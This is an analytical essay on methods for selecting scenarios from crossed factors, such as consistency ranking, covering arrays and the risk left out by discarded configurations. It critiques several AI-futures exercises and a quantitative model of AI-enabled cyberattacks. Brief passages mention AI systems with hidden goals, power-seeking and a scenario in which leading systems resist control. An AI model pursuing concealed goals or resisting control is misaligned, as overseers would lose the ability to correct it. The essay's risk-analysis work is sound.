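Cross-consistency assessment deletes a configuration if even one of its pairs of values is rejected. Seeve and Vilkkumaa think this can discard interesting configurations, so they rank configurations instead. Experts rate each pair of values from −3 (strongly inconsistent) to 3 (strongly consistent). A configuration's score is the average rating of its pairs, and the analyst keeps the 1,000 or 10,000 with the highest scores. For fields of 14 factors with four values each, their program ranked all 268 million configurations in under ten seconds on a laptop, so a group can change its ratings during a workshop and see the new ranking immediately.

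Averaging lets consistent pairs make up for inconsistent ones. If 44 of a configuration's 45 pairs are rated 1 and the last is rated −3, its average is 0.91. A configuration whose values are all unrelated gets 45 zeros and an average of 0, so it ranks below the one with the strongly inconsistent pair, although nothing prevents it from happening. Seeve and Vilkkumaa allow a rating of minus infinity for pairs that should rule out a configuration. This excludes configurations with impossible pairs, but the configuration of zeros still has an average of 0. Several unrelated misfortunes in the same month can overwhelm an emergency service, yet a ranking by consistency tends to put such combinations far down the list.

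### Choosing scenarios that differ

The top configurations in such a ranking are also likely to be similar. Changing one of a configuration's ten values affects only nine of its 45 ratings, so a very consistent configuration usually has close variants with nearly the same score.

Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces*, describe two faults in sets of scenarios. In some sets every scenario is close to business as usual, while others arbitrarily mix cautious scenarios with extreme ones. They propose choosing sets systematically for their diversity. Carlsen and colleagues applied their diversity measure to existing storylines from climate research and found them less diverse than they could have been. Carlsen and Talebian later examined six major global sets and found them relatively diverse, but noted a trade-off in size, since a larger set may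 cover more possible futures or only add redundant scenarios.

A simple measure of diversity is the number of factors in which two configurations differ. In *Identification of a small reliable and efficient set of consistent scenarios*, Tietje (2005) developed three selection methods, one of them based on a distance measure for whole sets, and tested them on a large case study. He reports that the methods selected similar scenarios. This agreement gives some support to the methods, but it can't show that the expert ratings were right, because all three methods used the same ratings.

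Seeve and Vilkkumaa object that maximizing distance can leave some values out of the final set entirely. This is easy to see if the measure treats "low", "medium" and "high" as points on a line, because the extremes are furthest apart and "medium" may never be chosen. They therefore require every value to occur at least once. In symbols, let xₙ be 1 if the analyst selects configuration n and 0 if she doesn't. For every value m,

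Σ xₙ ≥ 1, summed over the configurations n that contain m.

The computer searches for the smallest selection that meets this condition. If several are equally small, it selects the one whose least consistent member has the highest consistency.

Their example is an electricity company. Three of its factors are the type of competition (four values), the share of customers who leave each year (three) and technology (three), which gives 36 configurations. The most consistent has traditional competitors, few departing customers and slow digitalisation, with the maximum score of 3. Four of the six most consistent configurations each contain a value that the other five lack: one has the middle value for departing customers, one has the middle value for technology, and two have their own types of competition. Together these four include all ten values, so the computer drops the other two, which scored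 highest.

The same researchers describe a real application from 2017, when Finland's National Emergency Supply Organization wanted scenarios for 2030. This network of public bodies has to keep essential production and infrastructure going in a crisis. After 20 expert interviews, a project group chose ten factors with four values each, giving 1,048,576 configurations and 720 pairs of values. Consultants rated the pairs, and the client's representatives discussed the ratings and revised some of them. The computer then kept the 10,000 most consistent configurations, just under 1% of the total.

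Four scenarios could have covered all 40 values, but the client wanted five, including some with combinations of values that the 10,000 might not include. The group therefore chose by hand, using a map that places similar configurations close together. A flat map can't show all the differences between configurations of ten factors, and this one captured about 31% of the variation. Two of the five final scenarios looked more alike on it than they were. The software reduces this problem by displaying all the values of any point the user clicks.

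Four such scenarios cover 100% of the values but at most 180 of the 720 pairs of values, or a quarter, because each scenario contains only 45 pairs. A fifth raises the maximum to 225. A reader told only that coverage was complete will probably think the scenarios are much more thorough than they are.

Diversity also does not measure harm. In a study of infrastructure in the Volta, Orange and Zambezi basins, Carlsen and other researchers combined diversity with vulnerability, a criterion that accounts for where a policy would do badly. They added the criteria one at a time to see how each changed the selection. Combining the two suits a risk analyst better than using diversity alone, provided she can estimate how the policy would fare in each configuration.

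### Splitting the field into linked tables

A group can build several small tables instead of one large one. It puts factors that strongly affect one another in the same table, prunes each table separately and then crosses the remaining configurations. With two tables of five factors, each factor having five values, each table has 3,125 configurations. The two tables need 500 judgements in total, compared with 1,125 for a single table of all ten factors. If the group keeps eight configurations from each table, it has 64 combinations to consider, few enough to judge each as a whole.

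In Ritchey's study of Swedish waste, a single table for strategies and outside developments would have had more than 716 million configurations. The analysts kept the two in separate tables and cut each one down, which left 3,840 combinations.

The group avoids 625 judgements, one for each pair of values from different tables. Skipping them does little harm if the tables hardly affect each other. A worse danger is that the group discards a condition that seems harmless in its own table but would be disastrous combined with one from the other. Suppose one table describes a hospital and the other the region around it. "Generator with fuel for one day" looks harmless in the hospital's table, and "power lines down and roads closed for three days" looks manageable in the regional one. If the group drops either as unremarkable before combining the tables, it will never consider the scenario in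 which the hospital has no electricity on the second day.

Shared factors can sometimes connect the tables. If the region affects the hospital only through the lengths of the power cut and the road closure, the group can include both factors in each table and join only combinations with the same values for both. This loses nothing as long as the group keeps every surviving combination until the tables are joined.

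### Showing every pair at least once

Software testers have a similar problem. A program with ten settings and five options for each can run in 9.77 million ways, and nobody can test them all. Testers use covering arrays, small sets of configurations in which every pair of values occurs at least once. For the invented AI race, with its three factors of two values, four configurations are enough to show all 12 pairs:

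| Race | Oversight | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Strong | Few |
| Cooperative | Weak | Many |
| Competitive | Strong | Many |
| Competitive | Weak | Few |

The table omits the most dangerous future, "competitive, weak, many", although it contains each pair of that future's values. The four configurations that are not in the table also form a covering array, and that array includes this future. Because both arrays cover every pair, an analyst who looks only at pair coverage has no reason to prefer the second.

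With ten factors of five values, each configuration contains 45 of the 1,125 pairs, so the array needs at least 25 configurations. Exactly 25 would be enough only if no pair occurred twice, which is impossible with so many factors. Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues (2019), in *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays*, give 29 as the exact minimum for seven factors of five values, and ten factors need at least as many. Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010), in *Covering and radius-covering arrays*, put the minimum for ten factors between 29 and 36, the smallest size known. They search for arrays partly by simulated annealing, in which a computer makes random changes to an array and sometimes accepts a change for the worse to avoid getting stuck.

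Thirty-six configurations are few enough to read in an afternoon. But they contain at most 4,320 of the 15,000 sets of three values. The tables that Colbourn and colleagues compiled show how quickly the arrays grow if the analyst wants to see larger sets:

| Every set of | Number of sets | Fewest configurations possible | Best known array in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 values | 1,125 | at least 29 | 36 |
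| 3 values | 15,000 | at least 145 | 185 |
| 4 values | 131,250 | at least 725 | 1,245 |
| 5 values | 787,500 | at least 3,625 | 8,169 |
| 6 values | 3,281,250 | at least 16,875 | 44,368 |

A covering array from such a table ignores rejected pairs. If pruning leaves only 1% of the field, probably none of the array's 36 configurations survives. Deleting the inconsistent ones afterwards would therefore defeat the array's purpose of covering every pair. The computer has to build the array from consistent configurations instead, and Kokkala and colleagues mention a variant of covering arrays with forbidden pairs. Such an array may need more than 36 configurations, and it can include only pairs that occur in at least one surviving configuration.

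### How many factors does it take to cause a failure?

Covering arrays make sense if a combination of a few values is enough to cause a problem. Hiess and Kampel (2025), in *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays*, cite analyses of failure reports in which combinations of at most four to six input parameters caused most software failures, depending on what the software is used for. They add that arrays containing every combination of four to six values come close to exhaustive testing in some cases. In the ten-factor field, such arrays would have between 1,245 and 44,368 configurations, too many for a panel to discuss, though a computer can test them.

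It's doubtful whether these figures apply to social risks. Programmers write explicit conditions, most of which probably mention only a few variables, so a few variables can set off a fault. Governments and companies don't follow written conditions of this kind when they respond to one another. Safety engineers also add barriers so that no small combination of failures can cause a disaster. If a plant has six independent barriers, an accident requires a starting event and the failure of all six, and an array built for sets of four values may not contain that combination.

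A software tester can also run the program and watch it fail, whereas an analyst has to judge a scenario by reading it and may miss the fatal combination. Failure reports describe only the failures that somebody encountered and traced to a cause, so faults that depend on nine conditions may be more common than the reports suggest, in software and elsewhere. The evidence gives a risk analyst good reason to think that pairs of conditions are not enough, but little reason to think that sets of six are enough.

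### Letting one configuration stand for many

Another way to shorten the list is to group similar configurations and study one from each group. Johansen's six classes of threats to Norway are a small example. *Simulation-Based Generation and Analysis of Multidimensional Future Scenarios with Time Series Clustering* extends the idea to simulated futures, grouping them by how several outcomes develop over time.

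The number of groups needed depends on how similar their members must be. Colbourn and colleagues also study sets of configurations chosen so that every possible configuration is within a given number of changes of one in the set. With ten factors of five values each, if every configuration must match a chosen one in at least six factors, the set must contain at least 162 configurations, and the smallest known has 875. With only five scenarios, at least 96% of configurations differ from all five in at least half their factors. Pruning may remove many of these distant configurations, but an analyst shouldn't assume that a handful of scenarios represents the rest when so few configurations are close to any of them.

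Configurations that look similar in the table can also differ in the damage they cause. Two may differ in only one factor out of ten, but that factor may be whether anybody can switch the system off. Grouping configurations by their consequences is safer. Salo and colleagues note that if the consequences depend mainly on a few factors, it may be enough to estimate them for pairs or triples of values. If damage depends on exactly three of the ten factors, 125 groups can replace the 9.77 million configurations without making the risk estimate less accurate. An analyst who isn't sure of this can give each group the damage of its worst member, which may make the estimate too high but not too low.

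### The probability outside the chosen few

Whichever rule the analyst uses, she may be tempted to add up the risk of the scenarios she kept. Salo and colleagues warn that the result need not be conservative, meaning that the real risk may be higher. The probability of a disaster is

P(disaster) = Σ P(s) × P(disaster given s),

summed over all configurations s. No term is negative, so leaving out configurations lowers the total whenever any of them could lead to disaster, unless the analyst raises the other terms to compensate.

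Suppose twenty independent factors each take their usual value with probability 0.9 and one unusual value otherwise, which gives 1,048,576 possible configurations. The configuration with every factor at its usual value is by far the most probable, but its probability is only 0.9²⁰ = 0.12. If the analyst keeps the eight most probable configurations, she covers 22% of the total probability. To cover 95%, she would need about 5,800.

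Suppose a disaster happens whenever at least four factors take unusual values, which has a 13% chance. The 1,351 most probable configurations all have three or fewer unusual values, so an analyst who studied all of them would find no disaster and might report a risk of zero. Rescaling their probabilities to add to one would still give zero. She can conclude only that the risk is between zero and the total probability of the configurations she left out, which is 13% here and would be 78% if she had studied only the eight most probable.

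A covering array can contain even less of the probability. Hiess and Kampel give an array of only 18 configurations that covers every combination of values for any three of twenty two-valued factors. Each unusual value has to occur in at least eight of the 18, so the average configuration has about half its factors at unusual values. A configuration with ten unusual values has a probability of about one in 29 billion. The array is useful for finding interactions, but we can learn almost nothing about the risk from its share of the total probability.

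Engineers who plan electricity supply face a similar problem when they have too many scenarios for their calculations. Dupačová, Gröwe-Kuska and Römisch (2003), in *Scenario reduction in stochastic programming*, choose a subset of a given size and give it new probabilities, so that the result is as close as possible to the original distribution. This is better than just dropping scenarios, because the remaining ones take over the probability of those removed. But the analyst must start with a probability for every scenario, which consistency judgements don't provide. A rare scenario may also be removed because losing it hardly changes the distribution, even if it is the only one with a blackout.

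### When a few scenarios are enough

Many people who build scenarios don't intend to add up their probabilities. Seeve and Vilkkumaa want scenarios that help an organisation prepare for a range of plausible futures, some of which may be improbable. A fire drill is useful even though it rehearses only one of countless possible fires, and that particular fire is very unlikely. Salo and colleagues accept much of this, and say that leaving out scenarios may not be a major concern when the stakes are low or the main purpose is to help an organisation learn.

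The reply works when a stress test finds a weakness, since one scenario is enough to show that a plan can fail, but it works less well when the plan passes. The Finnish scenarios served as a basis for contingency plans in particular industries and for measures that would be necessary in every scenario. A measure that is useful in five very different futures is probably a good investment, but testing those five can't show that the country is safe in the rest. Seeve and Vilkkumaa say that strategic choices require some judgement about how likely the scenarios are, and that their method gives no guidance on this.

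An analyst should therefore choose a rule by what she wants to do with the result:

| Rule | What it keeps | What it discards | Suitable purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two main factors | Four combinations of extremes | Middle values, and nearly all combinations of the other factors | A quick first discussion |
| Cross-consistency assessment | Everything without a rejected pair | Whatever the group thinks impossible | Clearing the field before using another rule |
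| Cross-impact balance analysis | Configurations that support themselves | Temporary states, however harmful | Finding where a system could settle |
| Highest average consistency | Values that go well together | Coincidences of unrelated events | Plausible background stories |
| Every value once, in the fewest scenarios | All values | Most pairs | Strategy workshops |
| Vulnerability and diversity | Varied cases in which a policy does badly | Cases that the analyst's model treats as harmless | Stress tests |
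| Linked tables | Detail within each table | Combinations whose halves looked unremarkable | Problems with loosely connected parts |
| Grouping | One configuration from each group | Differences within a group | Summaries, or risk estimates if damage is the same throughout a group |
| Covering array | Every pair, or every larger set of a chosen size | Most sets above that size | Looking for unexpected interactions |
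| Highest probability | The likeliest configurations | Rare ones, which may be likely taken together | Forecasts |

The order of the steps also matters. In the Finnish study, ranking by consistency removed 99% of the configurations before the group looked for variety. A group looking for dangers could instead delete only the clearly impossible pairs, build a covering array from what remains, and judge how badly each configuration in it could turn out. It could then choose a varied few of the harmful ones to write up as stories. For ten factors with five values each, this might add only a few dozen judgements to the 1,125 the group has already made about pairs.

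## What happened when the factors of advanced AI development were crossed?

The first detailed attempt to cross the factors of AI development produced a table with more than 15 million configurations. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey wanted to map the paths that advanced AI could take and the dangers of each to international security in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2022; published in *Futures* in 2023). Other groups have since used much smaller tables, which allowed them to examine the configurations.

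### Fourteen factors and four futures

Kilian and colleagues divided AI development into 14 factors with three or four values each. They asked AI researchers, risk analysts and members of online AI safety forums to rate each value separately on how likely it was and how much it would affect society and security if it came about. They received 79 surveys on likelihood but only 42 on impact, perhaps because the impact questions called for more speculation.

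The table gives the average likelihood ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. "Takeoff" means how fast AI progresses towards and beyond human ability. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a system as capable as people in every field.

| Factor | Values and likelihood ratings |
|---|---|
| Capability | low 0.27, moderate 0.62, network of interacting systems 0.66, AGI 0.51 |
| Takeoff | slow 0.33, moderate and uncontrolled 0.55, moderate and competitive 0.55, fast 0.45 |
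| Spread of the technology | decentralised 0.49, several leading companies 0.66, one project 0.38 |
| Time until advanced AI | under 20 years 0.42, 20 to 40 years 0.66, over 40 years 0.43 |
| Cause of acceleration | better use of existing computers 0.56, new insight 0.71, new data or robot bodies 0.54 |
| Technical approach | current 0.50, new 0.60, hybrid 0.72 |
| Race | cooperation 0.37, isolation 0.49, monopolies 0.63, arms race 0.67 |
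| Main kind of risk | misuse 0.62, failures 0.74, gradual social harm 0.61 |
| Main technical danger | misaligned goals 0.74, power-seeking 0.65, hidden goals learned in training 0.57 |
| Safety techniques | current ones suffice 0.42, new ones needed 0.69, each system needs its own 0.53 |
| Developer | group of states 0.38, one state 0.60, company or institute 0.70, individual 0.31 |
| Region | US and Western Europe 0.78, Asia-Pacific 0.54, Africa or Latin America 0.27 |
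| International governance | weak 0.44, moderate 0.49, strong 0.43 |
| Companies' safety standards | declining 0.39, improving 0.54, strong 0.49 |

These ratings and timelines are from 2022, when respondents thought advanced AI would most likely arrive between about 2042 and 2062. Progress since then has been very fast. According to *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a report by the British Government Office for Science, the length of software tasks that leading models complete about half the time rose from four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The ratings are therefore now a poor guide to the future, but we can still use them to check the method.

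Four factors have four values and ten have three, which gives 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 configurations. The online call for participants, *AI Alternative Futures*, described these as too many to evaluate independently. The researchers scored pairs of values instead. For each pair, they averaged the two likelihood ratings and the two impact ratings. They grouped the resulting 1,120 "scenario pairs" with k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of clusters so that each point is close to its cluster's average. They chose four clusters and wrote up four futures.

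In "Balancing Act", countries turn inward, AI improves slowly for more than 40 years, and cyberattacks are the main danger. In "Accelerating Change", giant companies take power from states, and AI develops faster than institutions can cope with. In "Shadow Intelligent Networks", many limited systems together become generally intelligent. In "Emergence", an arms race leads to a fast takeoff in Asia within 20 years. Kilian and colleagues rated "Emergence" as the least likely of the four scenarios and the one with the worst consequences.

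### An average says nothing about how two values interact

Kilian and colleagues counted the 15 million configurations but never examined them, and the pair scores can't replace such an examination. Each pair's score is the average of its two likelihood ratings. AGI is rated 0.51 and a competitive takeoff 0.55, so the pair scores 0.53. If the ratings were probabilities, the probability of both couldn't exceed 0.51. It would be 0.28 if the two were independent, and it could be as low as 0.06. Every pair with unequal ratings has the same problem, because the average is always higher than the lower rating.

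The ratings can't be probabilities, because only one of the three timelines can come true, yet their ratings add up to 1.51. The ratings for every other factor in the table also add up to more than 1. Even if we read the ratings as degrees of plausibility, they don't show whether one value makes another more or less likely, because the survey never asked about two values together.

For example, an arms race (0.67) and strong international governance (0.43) together score 0.55, while cooperation (0.37) and strong governance score only 0.40. Kilian and colleagues define strong governance as including multilateral agreements and measures to verify them. By these scores, such agreements are more plausible alongside an arms race than alongside cooperation, which hardly anyone would say if asked about the pairs directly.

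The researchers also calculated correlations between the ratings. They found one group of values around slow or widely shared progress, and another around a fast takeoff and centralised control. Correlations show which ratings vary together, but people still have to judge whether one development promotes another or whether the two can coexist.

Another problem is that clustering groups pairs with similar scores, whether or not their values fit together. An arms race with strong governance has an average impact of 0.505 and a likelihood of 0.55, while a competitive takeoff driven by new data or robot bodies has 0.485 and 0.545. K-means will almost certainly put these two pairs in the same cluster, although they have no particular connection. Averaging also makes a very dangerous value look moderate when it is paired with a mild one. A risk analyst would want to know whether strong governance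 could contain a fast takeoff, but the method only places that pair near the middle of the impact scale.

A cluster of pairs can contain several values of one factor, so the researchers still had to choose one value per factor for each of the four futures. These futures range roughly from the mildest values to the most severe. Each contains 91 pairs, so together they can cover at most 364 of the 981 possible pairs. As the study describes them, none of the four features international cooperation.

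### Why 1,120 pairs is too many

The figure of 981 is calculated from the published table. Kilian and colleagues report 47 values, but their results table and their calculation of the number of configurations both include only 46. Even 47 values would form only 1,081 pairs, including impossible pairs from the same factor. The 1,120 pairs therefore can't be what remained after the researchers removed inconsistent pairs from the published table.

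A possible explanation is in the study's appendix, which defines three additional values for ways that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could emerge from networks of weaker systems. Labels that seem to refer to these values also appear in the analysis of correlations. If the researchers included the three values as a fifteenth factor, there would be 981 + 3 × 46 = 1,119 pairs, one fewer than they report. The consistency check would then have removed pairs within the same factor and rejected almost none as implausible. The table would also have 45 million configurations instead of 15 million.

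Kilian and colleagues concede that experts have a poor record of predicting AI, that some factors depend on others, and that the values are not all mutually exclusive. For instance, the first timeline ends in 2040 and the second begins in 2035. The researchers told respondents to rate each value independently and planned to evaluate the dependencies separately. In the discussion under the call for participants, the survey's author called it "rather ambiguous" and considered repeating the exercise with a workshop.

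A workshop would have been a good idea. A group that spent one minute on each pair could judge all 981 for consistency in a little over 16 hours, well within the two to six days that Ritchey's groups usually need. Rejecting even a tenth of the pairs at random would leave about 1,000 configurations, which a patient analyst could read.

### Smaller tables for governments

Kilian and colleagues and several other groups have crossed factors of AI development as a whole, whereas researchers who model misuse cross attackers with targets. The OECD (2024), an organisation of mostly rich countries, used two factors and kept all four combinations: how far global governance achieves safety, and how far it achieves wide access. GO-Science used five factors in 2023 and six in 2026. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) used nine for a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations,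 a European think tank.

| Exercise | Factors | Combinations | How the group reduced them | Final scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | 2 with 2 values | 4 | No reduction | 4 |
| GO-Science, 2023 | 5 with 2 extremes | 32 | Removed implausible combinations, leaving 13, then held a vote | 5 |
| GO-Science, 2026 | 6, scored from 1 to 5 | 64, counting only extremes | Research and expert judgement | 5 |
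| Özcan and colleagues | 9 yes-or-no questions | 512 | Rejected pairs and triples, grouped the rest, consulted experts | 5, with two endings each |
| Kilian and colleagues | 14 with 3 or 4 values | 15,116,544 | Clustered scored pairs | 4 |

With five factors and two extremes each, GO-Science had only 40 pairs to judge in 2023. It tested each outcome against every other, and experts then voted for the five scenarios that they found most diverse and informative. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) gives each of the five a score from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on every factor:

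| Scenario | Access | Safety | Cooperation between countries | Capability | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| AI "Wild West" | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

In the five scenarios, the most advanced AI is unsafe wherever many people have access to it and fairly safe wherever a few companies control it. The 32 combinations also included unsafe AI controlled by a few companies and safe AI that many people could access. GO-Science may have removed these as implausible, or the experts may have preferred other scenarios, and it doesn't specify which in its summary of the method. The pattern may only reflect how people chose the scenarios, but a minister who tests a policy against these five could easily conclude that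 concentrating control of AI makes it safe.

No scenario scores above 3 for global cooperation, although half of the 32 combinations included the cooperative extreme. GO-Science deliberately left out largely benign futures. It explains that most of the experts it consulted thought reducing the risks and securing the benefits would require policy intervention, which the scenarios omit so that policymakers can test their own ideas on them. Leaving out benign futures is reasonable for a stress test, but cooperation alone doesn't make a future benign, since governments could cooperate closely and still all rely on the same unsafe system.

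The 2026 scenarios fill both gaps. In "Augmented Growth", which GO-Science added to balance risks and opportunities, global cooperation scores 5. In "Take-Off", the United States controls access to the leading systems, which have concealed goals and resist control. Crossing the factors had already produced both combinations of extremes (high cooperation, and concentrated but unsafe AI) in the 2023 table, but the scenario selection left them out.

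In the update, GO-Science also responded to reviewers' comments by splitting a 2023 factor that had covered both how widely people use AI and how this affects their jobs. "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy" now have the same score for capability (3) and similar scores for adoption (4 and 5), but they score 2 and 4 for labour displacement. A reader could not tell from capability and adoption alone that unemployment remains stable in the first and reaches the level of a recession in the second.

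Neither set has a scenario in which the most advanced AI is both widely available and safe. The 2023 set included very capable AI that few people use, in "Unpredictable Advanced AI", but the new set does not. GO-Science generally assumes in the new scenarios that more capable systems spread further, although it concedes that high capability and low adoption could occur together.

### Nine yes-or-no questions

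The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 candidate factors and kept nine that were as causally independent as possible. It turned each into a question with a fairly precise threshold, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, or whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, have agreed on binding limits to AI development. The team then looked at pairs and triples of answers and rejected those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant.

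It published four of these rejections with reasons, so readers can check them. If these four were the only rejections, 210 of the 512 combinations would remain.

One rejected pair combines an escalating race between the American and Chinese governments with the absence of automated AI research. The Centre argues that AI would probably not become such a high priority for national security without the rapid progress that automation brings. But governments often invest in a weapon because they expect it to work, and the two governments could each start a large project to automate research first.

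The team also rejected the pair in which AI research is not automated and nobody knows how to align highly capable systems, reasoning that misalignment is less dangerous at lower levels of capability. Taken literally, this rule excludes the situation the team was in when it wrote the scenarios. It also means that alignment is solved in every remaining future without automated research. The team probably meant only that it didn't need to vary alignment in those futures, which Ritchey's entry "not relevant" would have expressed without excluding anything.

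The third rejection covers combinations in which one developer is at least a year ahead of all others, the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, and there is no international agreement. The first two conditions contradict each other if the leader is American, but both hold if a Chinese developer is a year ahead of everyone, because the American lead is then negative. The rule therefore removes the future in which China takes a clear lead without an international agreement. A separate value for a Chinese lead would have made this visible.

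In the last case, the Centre left out a combination that it did not consider unlikely. It wanted to concentrate on misuse of powerful open-weight models, so it dropped futures in which such models exist and large-scale misuse doesn't happen. This saves space, but the scenarios can't help a reader judge whether open models are dangerous, since the team assumed that they were. The published code for this rule contradicts the explanation, because it combines open-weight models with guardrails that fail, which is the case the team wanted to keep. This must be a slip, because the finished set includes a scenario in which criminals misuse open models on a large scale.

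The team grouped the remaining combinations into about ten stories and showed them to 20 outside experts, whose comments changed the set. For example, the team had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict. Some experts thought a long, tense standoff was also possible, so the arms race now has both endings. Factors the team had cut could also return at this stage. The team had dropped a Chinese move against Taiwan from the table because that factor mainly acts through others, but one of the final endings includes an invasion of Taiwan.

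The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents the five scenarios using only two variables, whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor dominates. This makes the scenarios much easier to remember, but it hides most of the choices that produced them. Readers who want to know why a particular future is absent have to consult the method.

### Cross-impact analysis before a release

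None of these exercises had experts estimate how much one development would change the probability of another. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* cites the study by Kilian and colleagues as an application of cross-impact analysis, but the study doesn't fit that paper's own description of the technique. As described there, the technique requires the probability of each event given each of the others, as Gordon's method does, and Kilian and colleagues never collected those probabilities.

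The paper advises AI companies to use the technique before major decisions such as releasing a new model. A company would list events that might follow over the next year or so, such as releases by competitors, new funding rounds and the founding of rival companies. Its experts would estimate how each event affects the others, and the company could then test how its own release would affect the full set of events. The paper suggests starting with the company's own staff and free software, and asking the experts for probabilities rather than scores from −3 to 3.

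This seems a better use of cross-impact analysis than a survey about the middle of the century. The release comes first, which avoids part of the problem in Gordon's method, where a random order of events could hide about half of a policy's effect. The company will also know within a year or two whether most of the listed events happened, so it can see which of its experts gave good estimates and rely on them more next time.

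Even so, the paper only "encourages" the technique, the weakest of its three grades of recommendation. It found no empirical studies of the technique's accuracy, and it warns that a full analysis can take several months, which is a long time for a company about to release a model. It also warns that random simulations may miss catastrophes, so a company worried about a rare disaster should calculate the highest probability of that disaster that its experts' answers allow, as Salo and colleagues do.

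## How do quantitative AI risk models choose which combinations to study?

Some researchers want to quantify the harm AI could do, for example as the expected yearly damage from one kind of misuse. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define risk modelling as mapping the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, together with estimating how likely and how severe the harm is. They think public risk models are not yet comprehensive, because most cover a single domain, such as cyberattacks, and usually leave out part of the causal chain.

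A detailed risk model takes so much work to build that its builders can model only a few scenarios. They often choose these by crossing factors, though they usually call this decomposing the "risk universe" rather than morphological analysis.

### From 560 combinations to nine scenarios

SaferAI, which studies AI risk management, chose which combinations to study for cyberattacks in two linked papers from December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out the procedure, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply it in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They considered five factors: the attacker, the target, the type of attack (or "vector"), the attacker's intent and the target's defences. They kept the first three, reasoning that the target determines the defences, and that the attacker and vector together determine the intent.

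The modelers took the values from existing lists where they could, so that others could repeat the work. The attacker levels come from a five-level scale by the research institute RAND, which runs from hobbyists to the most capable states. The targets come from the American and British governments' lists of critical sectors, and the seven attack vectors come from a study of real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. The methodology paper gives a total of 560 combinations without showing the multiplication. It is almost certainly 5 levels × 16 sectors × 7 vectors, since the American list has 16 sectors.

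Murray and colleagues changed the values before choosing the nine scenarios they modelled, so those scenarios are not simply nine of these 560. With the help of experts, they replaced the vectors with fuller descriptions, since an entry such as "phishing" is only one step in an attack. They also sorted the sectors into four groups, but the groups name only 13 sectors, so three on the American list (dams, nuclear facilities, and food and agriculture) were left out before anyone judged a combination.

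Murray and colleagues then combined attackers with targets, combined the resulting pairs with vectors, and applied four rules. They favoured scenarios that had been common, such as ransomware against companies. They removed unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. They kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to give attackers noticeable "uplift", meaning more successful attacks, more attacks or better-defended victims. Finally, they removed scenarios that closely resembled others.

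The uplift rule makes sense in a study of what AI adds, but it limits what the results can show. In seven of the nine scenarios, modeled risk was higher with the AI systems of the time. The researchers had picked scenarios where they expected AI to increase the risk, so this result doesn't mean that AI increases the risk of most kinds of cyberattack. In the other two, the expected uplift did not appear, at least with the AI of 2025. If the researchers overestimated uplift in those two, they may also have underestimated it elsewhere and dropped some scenarios in which AI would have helped the attacker.

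Only nine scenarios were modeled because each one takes a lot of work. Modelers need estimates of how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage follows, first without AI and then with AI of increasing ability. Nine human experts gave two rounds of estimates for a single scenario. The researchers also used language models as simulated experts to produce estimates at scale. These agreed closely with the human estimates on probabilities but often predicted much smaller increases from AI in quantities such as the number of attackers. Simulated experts would make it practical to model more scenarios, but they might understate the risk in each.

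### Five of twenty pairs

The published list is short enough to audit by hand. This table counts the scenarios for each pair of attacker and target group:

| Attacker level | Financially attractive or rich in data | Espionage and state interest | Critical infrastructure | Logistics and mobility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (hobbyists) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
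| 5 (most capable states) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Six of the nine scenarios concern financially attractive targets, and only five of the twenty pairs appear. No scenario covers logistics and mobility, the group that includes transport and the emergency services. Murray and colleagues don't explain this omission in their account of the selection. One possible reason is that they measure all harm in dollars. They acknowledge that cyberattacks can kill people, but an attack that delays ambulances for a day might look minor when measured by economic damage.

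The nine scenarios also cover only seven configurations of the three factors. Two scenarios describe the same attack by the same level of attacker on the same group of targets, and differ only in whether the firms are small or large. Another two differ only in whether the infrastructure facilities are small or large. Size therefore works as a fourth factor. It was reintroduced because it affects how well a target is defended, which the target group alone was supposed to determine.

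Every attacker level appears with just one target group, and every vector with just one attacker level, which makes some of the results hard to interpret. Murray and colleagues report that AI doesn't consistently help weaker attackers more than stronger ones, or the reverse. But a hobbyist in this list always commits fraud, and a level-4 attacker always sabotages infrastructure. If the modeled uplift differs between the two, the cause could be the attacker, the target or the type of attack. The two level-2 scenarios differ only in the type of attack, and the small and large targets differ only in size, but no pair of scenarios differs only in the attacker, which is the comparison needed to tell whether AI helps weaker or stronger attackers more.

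A covering array would separate the factors better. With five attacker levels, four target groups and seven vectors, 35 scenarios are enough to include every pair of values, though some of those pairs would be absurd. That is nearly four times the nine models SaferAI built. Adding up the damage from those nine would also leave out the probability of every combination SaferAI dropped. The methodology paper says that models must represent a sufficiently large part of the risk space before anyone can use them to decide whether to release an AI system, and these nine are still some way from doing that. Murray and colleagues do not recommend basing decisions on their exact numbers yet.

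### Choosing from the past when AI changes what is possible

The prevalence rule is attractive because common attacks do most of the present damage and produce data. Murray and colleagues need such data for their baseline, the level of risk without AI, and they deliberately use statistics from before attackers widely adopted AI. But an attack that only AI makes possible has no history, so the rule ranks it last, however much damage it could do.

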